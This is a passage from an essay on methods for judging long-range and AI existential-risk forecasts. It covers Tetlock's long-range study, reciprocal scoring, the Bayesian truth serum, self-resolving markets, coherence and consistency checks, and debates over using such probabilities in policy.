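*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), provides the best evidence on longer spans. They scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which would see their borders change or a region break away. The table gives Brier scores from 0 (best) to 1. The base-rate rule gives every country the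 frequency of change that later occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

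Specialists in nuclear proliferation did clearly better than non-specialists. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-specialists. On border disputes, specialists had no advantage, but both groups beat the base-rate rule. People can therefore make informative long-range forecasts on at least some slow-moving subjects, which counts against the strongest form of scepticism. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* takes that sceptical view, suggesting that long-range forecasts are closer to opinion polls than to predictions because so many intermediate events could turn out differently.

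The study was small, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which forecasters had a chance of doing well. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' advantage rests on few events. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the study cannot show whether anyone can tell 1% from 0.1%.

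Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear proliferation may be easier to forecast than border changes because the engineering of a bomb is better understood than the politics of borders. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparably settled theory, so the border questions may be the better guide. Errors on those questions grew with time about two and a half times as fast as errors on the proliferation questions.

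People who forecast well over a short period can also do worse over a longer one because they do not adjust enough for the extra years. Someone who sees a 10% risk in each five-year period, independent of the others, should put the risk over 25 years at 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most participants who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later estimates by less than this arithmetic requires.

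Comparing different questions can hide the effect of time on accuracy. The blogger niplav found almost no correlation between accuracy and time span in data from the forecasting sites Metaculus and PredictionBook, and questions that stayed open longer received slightly more accurate forecasts. On any given question, though, earlier forecasts were generally less accurate than later ones. Perhaps people ask easier questions about the distant future. A method that works well over one time span also may not work well over another. In *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, Dixon (2026) found that the benefit of a detailed economic model depended on both the quantity being forecast and how far in advance it was forecast.

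The 1997 participants also gave probabilities for the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in proliferation put the chance at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. Since there was no nuclear war, the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, with an average of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that top forecasters are "one ill-timed nuclear war from being knocked off their pedestal". The specialists' better record also does not help in choosing between the two groups' forecasts for the next century, because these were almost the same, at 40% and 42%.

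### How many rare events a test would need

One nuclear war could reverse that ranking because a single event says so little about a small probability. A simple calculation shows how many events a fair test would need. Suppose one forecaster gives every question in a set a probability of 1%, another gives every question 0.1%, and one of them is right. If p is the correct probability and q is the rival's, the expected difference between their logarithmic scores on each question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with natural logarithms:

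D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The difference between the two forecasters' scores on any one question is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so over n independent questions the expected weight of evidence is n × D. To reach a ratio of 20 to 1 in expectation, a test needs:

n = ln 20 / D

If 1% is right, D is 0.0141. Since ln 20 is about 3.00, the test needs about 210 questions. If 0.1% is right, D is 0.0067 and the test needs about 445. The table also includes the 2022 tournament's final medians for extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%, and a pair of everyday forecasts.

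| Correct probability | Rival's probability | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 213 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 445 |
| 3% | 0.38% | 83 |
| 0.38% | 3% | 160 |
| 70% | 50% | 36 |

The higher forecast is quicker to confirm because each event that happens favours it by a factor of 10, while each one that does not happen favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.009. If no events happened, it would take 331 questions for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the 0.1% forecast. A single event would then reduce those odds to 2 to 1, and it would take about 255 more questions without an event to restore them.

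These are averages, and luck matters a lot. If the true probability is 1%, there is only a 36% chance that the evidence will have reached 20 to 1 after 213 questions. There is a 12% chance that none of the 213 events happens, in which case the record will favour the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1.

The test requires a few hundred independent questions, and the two forecasters must disagree tenfold on every one. Two hundred questions about bank failures in the same year would not be independent, because banks tend to fail together. Even if all 38 of the tournament's questions had met these conditions, we could have expected a ratio of only about 1.7.

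Doubt about whether skill carries over weakens the result further. Suppose we start with even odds on whether Ana or Ben is better at judging rare events in banking and public health, and their record moves the odds to 20 to 1 in Ana's favor. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that whoever is better at those is also better at judging AI risk, and that otherwise the record is irrelevant. The chance that Ana is the better judge of AI risk is then 0.3 × 20/21 + 0.7 × 1/2, or about 64%, which is odds of less than 2 to 1. More questions about banks and epidemics could raise it to at most 65%, so evidence on whether the skill carries over would be far more useful than a longer record.

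### The questions due in 2030

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. They cover spending on computing research in the United States, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, the share of the American economy that comes from software, global temperature, and deaths from nuclear weapons. The institute wants to know whether the people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, and whether those who are accurate over eight years hold different views about existential risk.

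The first comparison would directly test whether skill carries over from one time span to another, at least among these participants. If success on the first 38 questions did not predict success in 2030, there would be little reason to expect it to predict success in 2100. A positive result would be weaker evidence, since it would cover eight years, not 78. It would also need a check by subject, because someone who always expects fast technological change could do well on AI in both periods without being a good forecaster of anything else. The questions on hydrogen and carbon capture will help with that check.

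One of the AI questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Naming a judge avoids the vagueness that Muehlhauser found in old forecasts, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology. Superforecasters put the chance of a yes at 1% and experts put it at 9%. A yes would therefore favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Even a yes would mainly be evidence about how fast AI is developing.

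## Testing a method without answers

While they wait for the 2030 results, organisers can test how well people predict each other's forecasts, whether one person's probabilities are consistent, and whether two teams using the same method reach similar results. None of these tests requires a known outcome, but a method can pass all of them and still give the wrong answer.

### Predicting another group's forecasts

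Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another group will forecast. The organiser usually divides people with good forecasting records into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person scores higher the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. This measure is called intersubjective because it depends on other people's judgements instead of the outcome. People can therefore learn their scores within days, even for a question about 2100.

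Reciprocal scoring resembles a contest Keynes described in 1936, in which newspaper readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs and win by matching the most popular choice. Keynes used it to explain how investors can end up guessing each other's opinions and lose sight of what a company is worth, a problem reciprocal scoring also has to avoid.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) compared the method with ordinary scoring on ten questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures, the oil price and the number of earthquakes on 30 June. For each, they gave a middle estimate and four other values to show how uncertain they were.

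The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, measured by a version of the Brier score. The second competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters. The third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions and competed for accuracy. The table gives median errors in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better.

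| Group | Error of middle estimates | Error of all five values | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Accuracy prizes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal prizes | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did better than the lottery group on both measures. Their middle estimates were about as accurate as those of people competing on accuracy (p = 0.40), but they did slightly worse on the full set of values (p = 0.03). The study also can't rule out a larger loss of accuracy. The two groups' average errors on the middle estimates differed by 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, while accuracy prizes improved the average error by only 0.18 over the lottery.

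The result shows that people work about as hard to predict a good panel's answers as to predict real outcomes, at least when the panel's answers are likely to be close to the truth. Participants read in the instructions that superforecasters were known to be very accurate, and the superforecasters had real outcomes to aim at, unlike a panel forecasting extinction by 2100.

### Why honesty might pay, and when it does not

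Suppose three people have to forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Someone who makes no effort says zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If all three say zero, none can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. Agreeing on 100 million or on 500 million is also an equilibrium.

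Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by adding assumptions. They assume that one of the three always does the serious work, that the others know such a person is taking part, that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number, and that the prize is large enough to justify the effort. Then 500 million is the only answer that can win.

They also give a more general model, in which a forecaster's pay-off is:

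U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is her forecast, θ is the true value, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of her effort e. The weights α and π are how much she cares about the truth and about the prize. More effort gives her more precise evidence. Under the model's assumption that everyone's evidence is right on average, her best estimate of θ is also her best estimate of f̄, so she can aim at both by reporting what she believes.

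This stops working if she thinks the others share a bias. Her best forecast is then a compromise:

f = (α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from others) / (α + π)

Suppose a forecaster believes a risk is 5%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize for matching them as about the truth. She should report (5% + 3 × 1%)/4, or 2%. A larger prize would encourage her to work harder but also push her report closer to 1%. If she cared only about the prize, she would say 1%, and everyone could make the same error with no reason to correct it. If the forecasters share a bias that nobody notices, they will all report their beliefs honestly and still score well.

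Karger and colleagues reply that the organiser should choose forecasters with a record of good calibration on many kinds of question. Panel members would then have little reason to expect bias from one another. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, adds that the forecasters must know that the others are good. If they expect weak forecasters to take part, even the strong ones will move towards a weak answer.

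A good forecasting record is a reasonable basis for trusting a panel on familiar subjects but a poor one on AI. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, so a reciprocal score based on a panel of them would have rewarded people for making the same mistake.

Private information causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others know may leave it out of her forecast, because the other team will probably miss it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But people who search the same websites do not have independent chances, and whoever finds the article must persuade about half of the team before its median moves much.

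The organiser also has to prevent laziness and cheating. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers and skip the research. Karger and colleagues recommend anonymous teams, more than two if possible, and outside judges who reward well-argued explanations.

### Two teams that agreed about COVID-19

Their second study used the method on questions that nobody could settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen successful forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next. They then predicted how many would die if the whole country immediately adopted each of eleven policies, such as closing schools or requiring masks, or either of two combinations of policies. Their bonuses depended on how close they came to the other team's median.

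The teams ranked the policies in much the same order by lives saved, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They thought a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, preventing more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. They ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, and a later study of European regions also found that limits on large gatherings did little. Other studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, though the one in the forecasting exercise was stricter than most American orders.

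Agreement with published research isn't strong evidence of forecasting skill, either. Astral Codex Ten points out that a forecaster might find the best available paper and report its results. Both teams drew on published epidemiological models, which could explain why they agreed.

Their forecasts of the total number of deaths were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and the forecasters thought there was a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths. By the end of September 2021, the count was already close to 317,000. One pandemic is a small test, and other published projections for 2020 were similar. But this case shows that two separate teams can agree closely about which policies are best and still greatly underestimate the number of deaths.

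The forecasters also did not always report what they believed. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15%. Seven people said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and four had suspected the other team of bias.

### Who predicted others best in the 2022 tournament

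The existential risk tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. The participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

People often assume that others think as they do, and that habit alone could explain why people with lower risk estimates look like better judges. Suppose the group's median estimate is 1%, and everyone guesses that the median is halfway between 1% and their own estimate. Someone who says 20% will guess 10.5%, which is 9.5 percentage points too high. Someone who says 0.1% will guess 0.55%, which is 0.45 points too low. The second person will look much better at predicting others, whatever the true risk is.

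The size of this effect depends on the scale. If people took the halfway point on a logarithmic scale, and the organiser measured errors on that scale, someone at 10% and someone at 0.1% would do equally well. In their later account of the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, as expected under this explanation.

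The result for "every source" is also weaker than it sounds, because participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found no tendency for participants who were more accurate on short-run questions to give lower estimates, although we would expect one if general forecasting skill explained the result.

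In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call intersubjective measures a "silver standard" and would trust one only where it reduces random variation or bias, or predicts checkable outcomes. They suggest pairing every long-run question with one about the other team's answer, so that researchers can eventually see whether the people who predicted the other team's answer well also predicted the outcome well. Until then, a good reciprocal score mainly shows that someone understands what other forecasters think.

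### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring penalises people who know they hold an unusual opinion. Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, published in 2004, proposed a way to reward honest answers even when they are unpopular. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how many others will choose each answer. The score for choosing an answer is:

ln(share of people who chose it / share that people predicted)

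The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it. People receive a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose the question is whether the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 is at least 1%. Everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the group will honestly say yes. A person's own opinion is a clue to which is true. By Bayes' rule, someone who believes the answer is yes should put the chance of the 60% case at 75%, and should therefore predict that half the group will say yes. Someone who believes the answer is no should put that chance at one third, and predict that a third of the group will say yes. If everyone reports honestly, the scores are:

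| Answer | If 60% say yes | If 20% say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 |

People with either belief do best by telling the truth. Someone who believes the answer is yes can expect a score of 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11, for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no. Someone who believes the answer is no can expect −0.28 for saying yes and 0.05 for saying no.

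Prelec's method works because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. The same tendency made the most worried participants in the tournament look like poor judges of the group's views. Karger and colleagues cite later research in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys.

The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions might divide. It also assumes that people who give the same answer draw the same conclusions about everyone else, and that each person expects the others to be honest. The assumption of shared beliefs is doubtful for AI risk, since sceptical and concerned forecasters often seem to start with different ones.

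A high score doesn't show that an answer is correct. If 60% of the group say yes, that answer scores 0.34 whether the true risk is 20% or one in a million. The scores would also be the same if everyone had formed their opinion after reading the same misleading article.

### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, traders make money by moving the price towards what eventually happens. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, from 2023, Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen propose a market that needs no outcome. People make forecasts one after another, and each can see the earlier ones. After every forecast, there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The organiser then pays nearly everyone according to how well their forecast matches the final one. If p is a person's forecast and r is the final forecast, the score is:

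r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

In expectation, this is highest when p equals the average final forecast the person expects. Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 10% and thinks later forecasters will learn something that moves the final forecast to either 28% or 4%. If she expects them to use the evidence well, she must give the 28% forecast a 25% chance, because 0.25 × 28% + 0.75 × 4% = 10%. Her best forecast is therefore 10%, which is what she believes.

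The last few forecasters have nobody better informed to match, so they receive a fixed payment. Because the closing time is random, nobody knows in advance that they will be among the last. The proof also requires forecasters to start from the same probability, understand how to infer information from earlier forecasts, and expect later forecasters to know more and report honestly. Even then, honesty is only approximately the best strategy, meaning that nobody can gain much by departing from it.

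This last requirement is hard to meet on AI risk. A later forecaster might have read more, but if they have only read more of the same disputed arguments, the final forecast may be no closer to the truth. A trader who expects the market to become more pessimistic for a bad reason would profit by making a more pessimistic forecast now.

Alexander describes a version that would eventually be tested against real events. People in one market would bet on the next market's estimate five years later, and so on until 2095, when people in a final market would bet on what happens by 2100. That could work for a question such as whether America's economy will be larger than China's. But nobody could collect the winnings from a correct bet on extinction.

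All three methods can make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that each person does best by being honest if the others are. People may still fail to reach that equilibrium if they misunderstand the rules or doubt each other's honesty. If they do reach it, the organiser learns what the group believes, but those beliefs may be wrong.

### Checking whether probabilities fit together

Coherence tests need only one person's answers, and they can check more than whether a set of probabilities adds up to 100%.

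| Test | What must hold | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outcomes | Probabilities that cover every possibility once add up to 100% | 5% extinction, 5% lesser collapse, 95% neither |
| Nested outcomes | A wider outcome is at least as likely as a narrower one | 3% extinction by 2100, 2% by 2200 |
| Conditional estimates | Their weighted average equals the overall estimate | 1% risk overall, but 50% if an event with a 10% chance happens |
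| Two formats | Both answers give the same probability | "1%" and "1 in 10,000" |

In the third row, the event alone contributes 10% × 50%, or 5%, so the overall risk cannot be 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for this mistake in their project with sceptical and concerned forecasters. For each possible crux, participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, the probability of the crux, and the risk if the crux happened. The researchers then calculated the risk these answers implied if the crux did not happen.

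If a participant's answers implied an impossible risk, Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participant to revise them. Six of the 647 sets of answers remained incoherent, either after revision or because the participant declined to change them. Another seven implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100%, which is possible but looked like a mistake. The researchers dropped all thirteen sets, or 2% of the total. Because participants could revise their answers, the 2% does not measure how often their first answers were incoherent.

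Rosenberg and colleagues warn that some sets may have been coherent by accident. Someone who chose all three probabilities at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely, would pass half the time. Each participant gave about 29 sets, and the chance of passing all of them this way is about one in 500 million, so these participants were clearly not guessing. But anyone can pass every time, without thinking about AI, by giving the same risk whether or not the crux happens.

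Asking for estimates in two formats tests whether the format affects the answers. Members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk as odds than as percentages. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could change the experts' figures greatly. Another suggested showing examples of rare events with percentages and common ones with odds, to help separate the format's effect from that of the examples.

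Weights can also be tested for coherence. Good's rule for combining evidence gives the same total whichever consideration comes first. Suppose Ana gives competition between developers a ratio of 2. She then gives the lack of a proven control method a ratio of 6, taking competition into account, for a combined ratio of 12. If she instead starts with the lack of a control method and gives it a ratio of 4, she must give competition a ratio of 3 after taking that into account. Any other answer means she has misjudged how the two considerations overlap.

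A coherent set of probabilities can still be far from the truth. Suppose Ana and Ben divide their estimates of existential catastrophe as follows.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 8% | 0.1% |
| Unrecoverable collapse without extinction | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Neither | 80.5% | 99.4% |

Both columns add up to 100%, and Ana's and Ben's earlier estimates for a world in which developers skip safety tests also average correctly. If the evidence supports a risk of 5%, Ana's total is about four times too high and Ben's is about eight times too low, but neither could discover the error by checking the arithmetic.

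### Consistency checks for language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of related questions, which makes coherence tests much more practical for models than for people. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) generates such questions automatically and measures how much a trader could make from contradictions in the answers. For example, suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. A trader could sell the model a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

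Researchers found that the more consistent forecasting systems also tended to have better Brier scores on questions with known answers. This is useful evidence because they can measure consistency immediately. But more capable systems may be better at both logic and forecasting, so making one system's answers more consistent would not necessarily make them more accurate. For example, a model that answered 50% to every question would pass the simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

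The comparison used ordinary questions, so it cannot show whether more consistent systems are more accurate on a question about extinction, where all the systems may have learned from the same arguments. Paleka and colleagues also released a set of questions that resolve by 2028, which will test the link between consistency and accuracy over a longer period.

### Whether two teams would reach the same weights

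If a method for weighing considerations works, two teams that apply it to the same evidence should reach similar weights. No published trial appears to have tested this for AI risk. The COVID-19 study had two teams, but it paid them to match each other and compared their forecasts rather than the weights they gave to particular pieces of evidence. The 25 British analysts who used the analysis of competing hypotheses had the same evidence and training, but only about a third chose the most probable tribe.

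A proper trial would give several teams the same documents, list of considerations and starting probability, and would not reward them for agreeing. Each team would record its weights before seeing anyone else's. Other teams would study the same documents without the method. If these teams agreed with each other as closely as the teams using the method did, the method would not have improved repeatability.

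Comparing only the final estimates could be misleading. Suppose one team gives four considerations weights of +7, +5, +2 and −3 decibans, and another gives them +5, +8, −1 and −1. Both totals are +11, so both teams would move from 1% to about 11%, although they disagree about the weight of every consideration and about whether the third raises or lowers the risk.

Comparing only the order of the weights could also be misleading. If the second team's weights were exactly twice the first team's, both teams would rank the considerations identically, but one would end at 11% and the other at 62%. The rank correlation of 0.83 in the COVID-19 study has the same limitation, because it measures agreement on the order of the policies but not on the size of their effects. A trial should therefore report the difference in decibans for each consideration and for the total.

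Two teams using the method could agree closely because they made the same mistake or worked from a one-sided set of documents. A large difference would be more informative. If their final odds differed by a factor of ten, at least one team would have to be wrong by a factor of three or more, so anyone using the method would have little reason to care whether it gave 2% or 3%.

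## Reporting the estimate and deciding what it can support

If Ana publishes only "20%", readers who disagree can't tell which of her judgements they dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose using such figures in policy, but think anyone who publishes one should explain the process and evidence behind it. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published claims and found that authors often gave neither their reasoning nor their degree of uncertainty, though including both would have taken little extra work. They think authors left these out mainly to protect their reputations, since an author who admits to being unsure seems less credible and one who sets out the reasoning gives critics something to attack.

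The table is a specimen of what Ana could publish instead. All its numbers are invented.

| Item | Ana's entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI causes human extinction, or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years |
| Period | 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2100 |
| Precautions assumed | Whatever governments and developers are likely to do |
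| Starting probability | 1% |
| Considerations and weights, in decibans | Developers aim at superhuman systems, +7.8; no proven method of control, +6.0; competition, +3.0; motives to respond to warnings, −3.0 |
| Estimate | 20% (19.5% before rounding) |
| Weights that matter most | The first two; with a likelihood ratio of 2 for each, the estimate would be 4% |
| Range | 4–38%, from varying the first ratio between 2 and 10 and the second between 2 and 6 |
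| Other people | Ben puts the same outcome at 0.6%; the first consideration accounts for 37% of the gap |
| What would change it | 22.5% if any of the five largest developers releases its most capable model without outside tests before the end of 2028; 12.5% if none does |

The line about precautions is easy to forget. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used the example of an asteroid to show why it matters. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to divert it, so a forecast that allowed for this might put the risk close to zero, even though the asteroid would still need to be diverted. Climate scientists can compare their forecasts with a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. The reader saw no equally clear baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

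Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep working to reduce a risk about as much as they do at the time of the estimate, and they suspect that this assumption overstates most risks. Ana's estimate also allows for new precautions. Either choice is reasonable, but two people who choose differently are answering different questions.

### One number, a range or a phrase

A single probability is easy to compare with other people's estimates and to use in calculating expected losses. But it does not show how much evidence supports it, and people interpret the same figure very differently. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

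A range shows that Ana is unsure, but she has to explain what it covers. She got 4–38% by varying two of her own ratios. It is not the spread of other people's answers, and she is not claiming a 90% chance that some true value lies inside it. Other assumptions could produce a much wider range. Beard and colleagues describe two papers that used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza will start a pandemic. The two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

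The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, reports probability and confidence separately, using words for both. Terms such as "likely" express a probability, while terms such as "high confidence" express how well founded its authors think a finding is, given the evidence and how far experts agree. Beard and colleagues recommend this as a model for research on existential risk. The confidence level conveys something close to what Keynes meant by weight, which a probability leaves out.

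The probability words work less well for rare events. The panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. Ben's 0.6% and a sceptic's one in a million would both fall under it, though they differ by a factor of 6,000. Ana would do better to keep her number and add a confidence level, as in "20%, low confidence".

### Whether a belief can be a range

Some philosophers think a range can be a person's actual probability for an event, as well as a way of reporting uncertainty. On their view, called imprecise probability, a rational person may have no single probability for the event. A set of probability functions represents the person's beliefs, and the range is made up of the values those functions give the event.

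*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against using a range instead of a single probability, but first gives an example that shows the appeal of ranges. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to estimate the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. There are no statistics or theories about such bags, so 54% seems no better supported than 18% or 91%. A range such as 10–80% seems to fit the evidence better, and more computing power would not narrow it.

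Elga objects that nobody has a good account of how a person with such beliefs should act. Suppose someone will be offered two bets, one right after the other, on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. She knows about both bets in advance, cares only about the money, and will not change her mind about H between them.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
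| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

If she has a single probability for H, she will accept at least one bet, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. If her probability is 10–80%, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to +$12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to +$10. Many rules philosophers have proposed for such cases allow her to refuse both bets. Elga considers this irrational because refusing both leaves her $5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not H is true, and she could have known this beforehand.

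She could avoid the trap by betting as if her probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then have to be worth exactly $45 to her. Elga argues that if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. One rule she could use is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected value, which Sahlin and Weirich defend against Elga's objection in *Unsharp sharpness*. By this rule she would refuse either bet if it were offered alone, since their worst-case expected values are −$5 and −$7.50. But if she has already accepted A, refusing B leaves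 her with a worst-case expected value of −$5, while accepting it guarantees her $5. If she foresees this, she will take both bets.

Roberts (2013) gives a different answer in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, arguing that Elga's objection fails if an imprecise belief is a case of vagueness, as when there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall.

Ana does not have to settle this dispute before she publishes. Elga's conclusion concerns perfectly rational people, and Ana may give a range because she can't tell whether her own probability is 15% or 25%. Elga also allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different precise probabilities. Ana can give 20% for use in calculations, and 4–38% to show how much that estimate depends on two of her judgements.

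### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of existential risk, but not to such forecasts as academic research or as a guide for companies. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials limited the open release of AI models, they would owe an explanation to everyone who stood to benefit from those models, and a probability of 10% would not be enough unless somebody could justify that number.

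Forecasters often justify an estimate with past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk may change by perhaps 20% if it chooses a different set of past drivers, but that is accurate enough for its purposes. For AI risk, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

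A reliable theory can take the place of past cases in estimating a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes can give exact odds of catching a suspect because he knows the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. The closest equivalent for AI is a forecast based on the human brain, such as Cotra's. They consider the assumptions behind such forecasts far shakier than the physics of asteroids, and the forecasts have no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

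That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as guessing when no past cases or theory support it. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The participants' written reasons seldom included a quantitative model and contained speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

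Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high overall. They cite selection bias and point out that a high P(doom) can be a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. They add that the logarithmic scoring rule sets no upper limit on the penalty when an event happens that a forecaster thought almost impossible, so an unsure forecaster will choose the higher end of their range.

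The point about scoring is weaker than the one about selection. The scoring rule rewards people for reporting the mean of their range, not its upper end. Someone who thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right should report about 3.4%. This is far above the middle value of 0.1%, but it is the right figure for calculating expected losses, so it isn't an exaggeration.

### Deciding without numbers

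Another reader of the essay replied that the unreliability of risk estimates also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting AI development. They write that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high.

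Governments have to set priorities whether or not anyone gives them a probability. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, makes this argument in reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who in 2022 called research on superforecasting a "masquerade". Taleb's group thought that forecasting tournaments were the wrong tool for estimating extreme risks and that society should focus on protecting itself from disasters that could spread through whole systems.

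Tetlock and his co-authors answered that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The US intelligence community had sponsored them to improve analysts' forecasts of near-term events, mostly ones with a probability between 10% and 90%. They also pointed out that governments can't afford to prepare fully for every possible disaster. Without some judgement of probability, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders.

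Under one proposal, forecasters try to tell real threats from false ones, and policy makers decide how many false alarms they will accept to catch a given share of the real threats. The table gives the proposal's illustrative figures, which are loosely based on tournament results.

| Share of real threats caught | False alarms with superforecasters | False alarms with ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
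| 50% | 16% | 31% |
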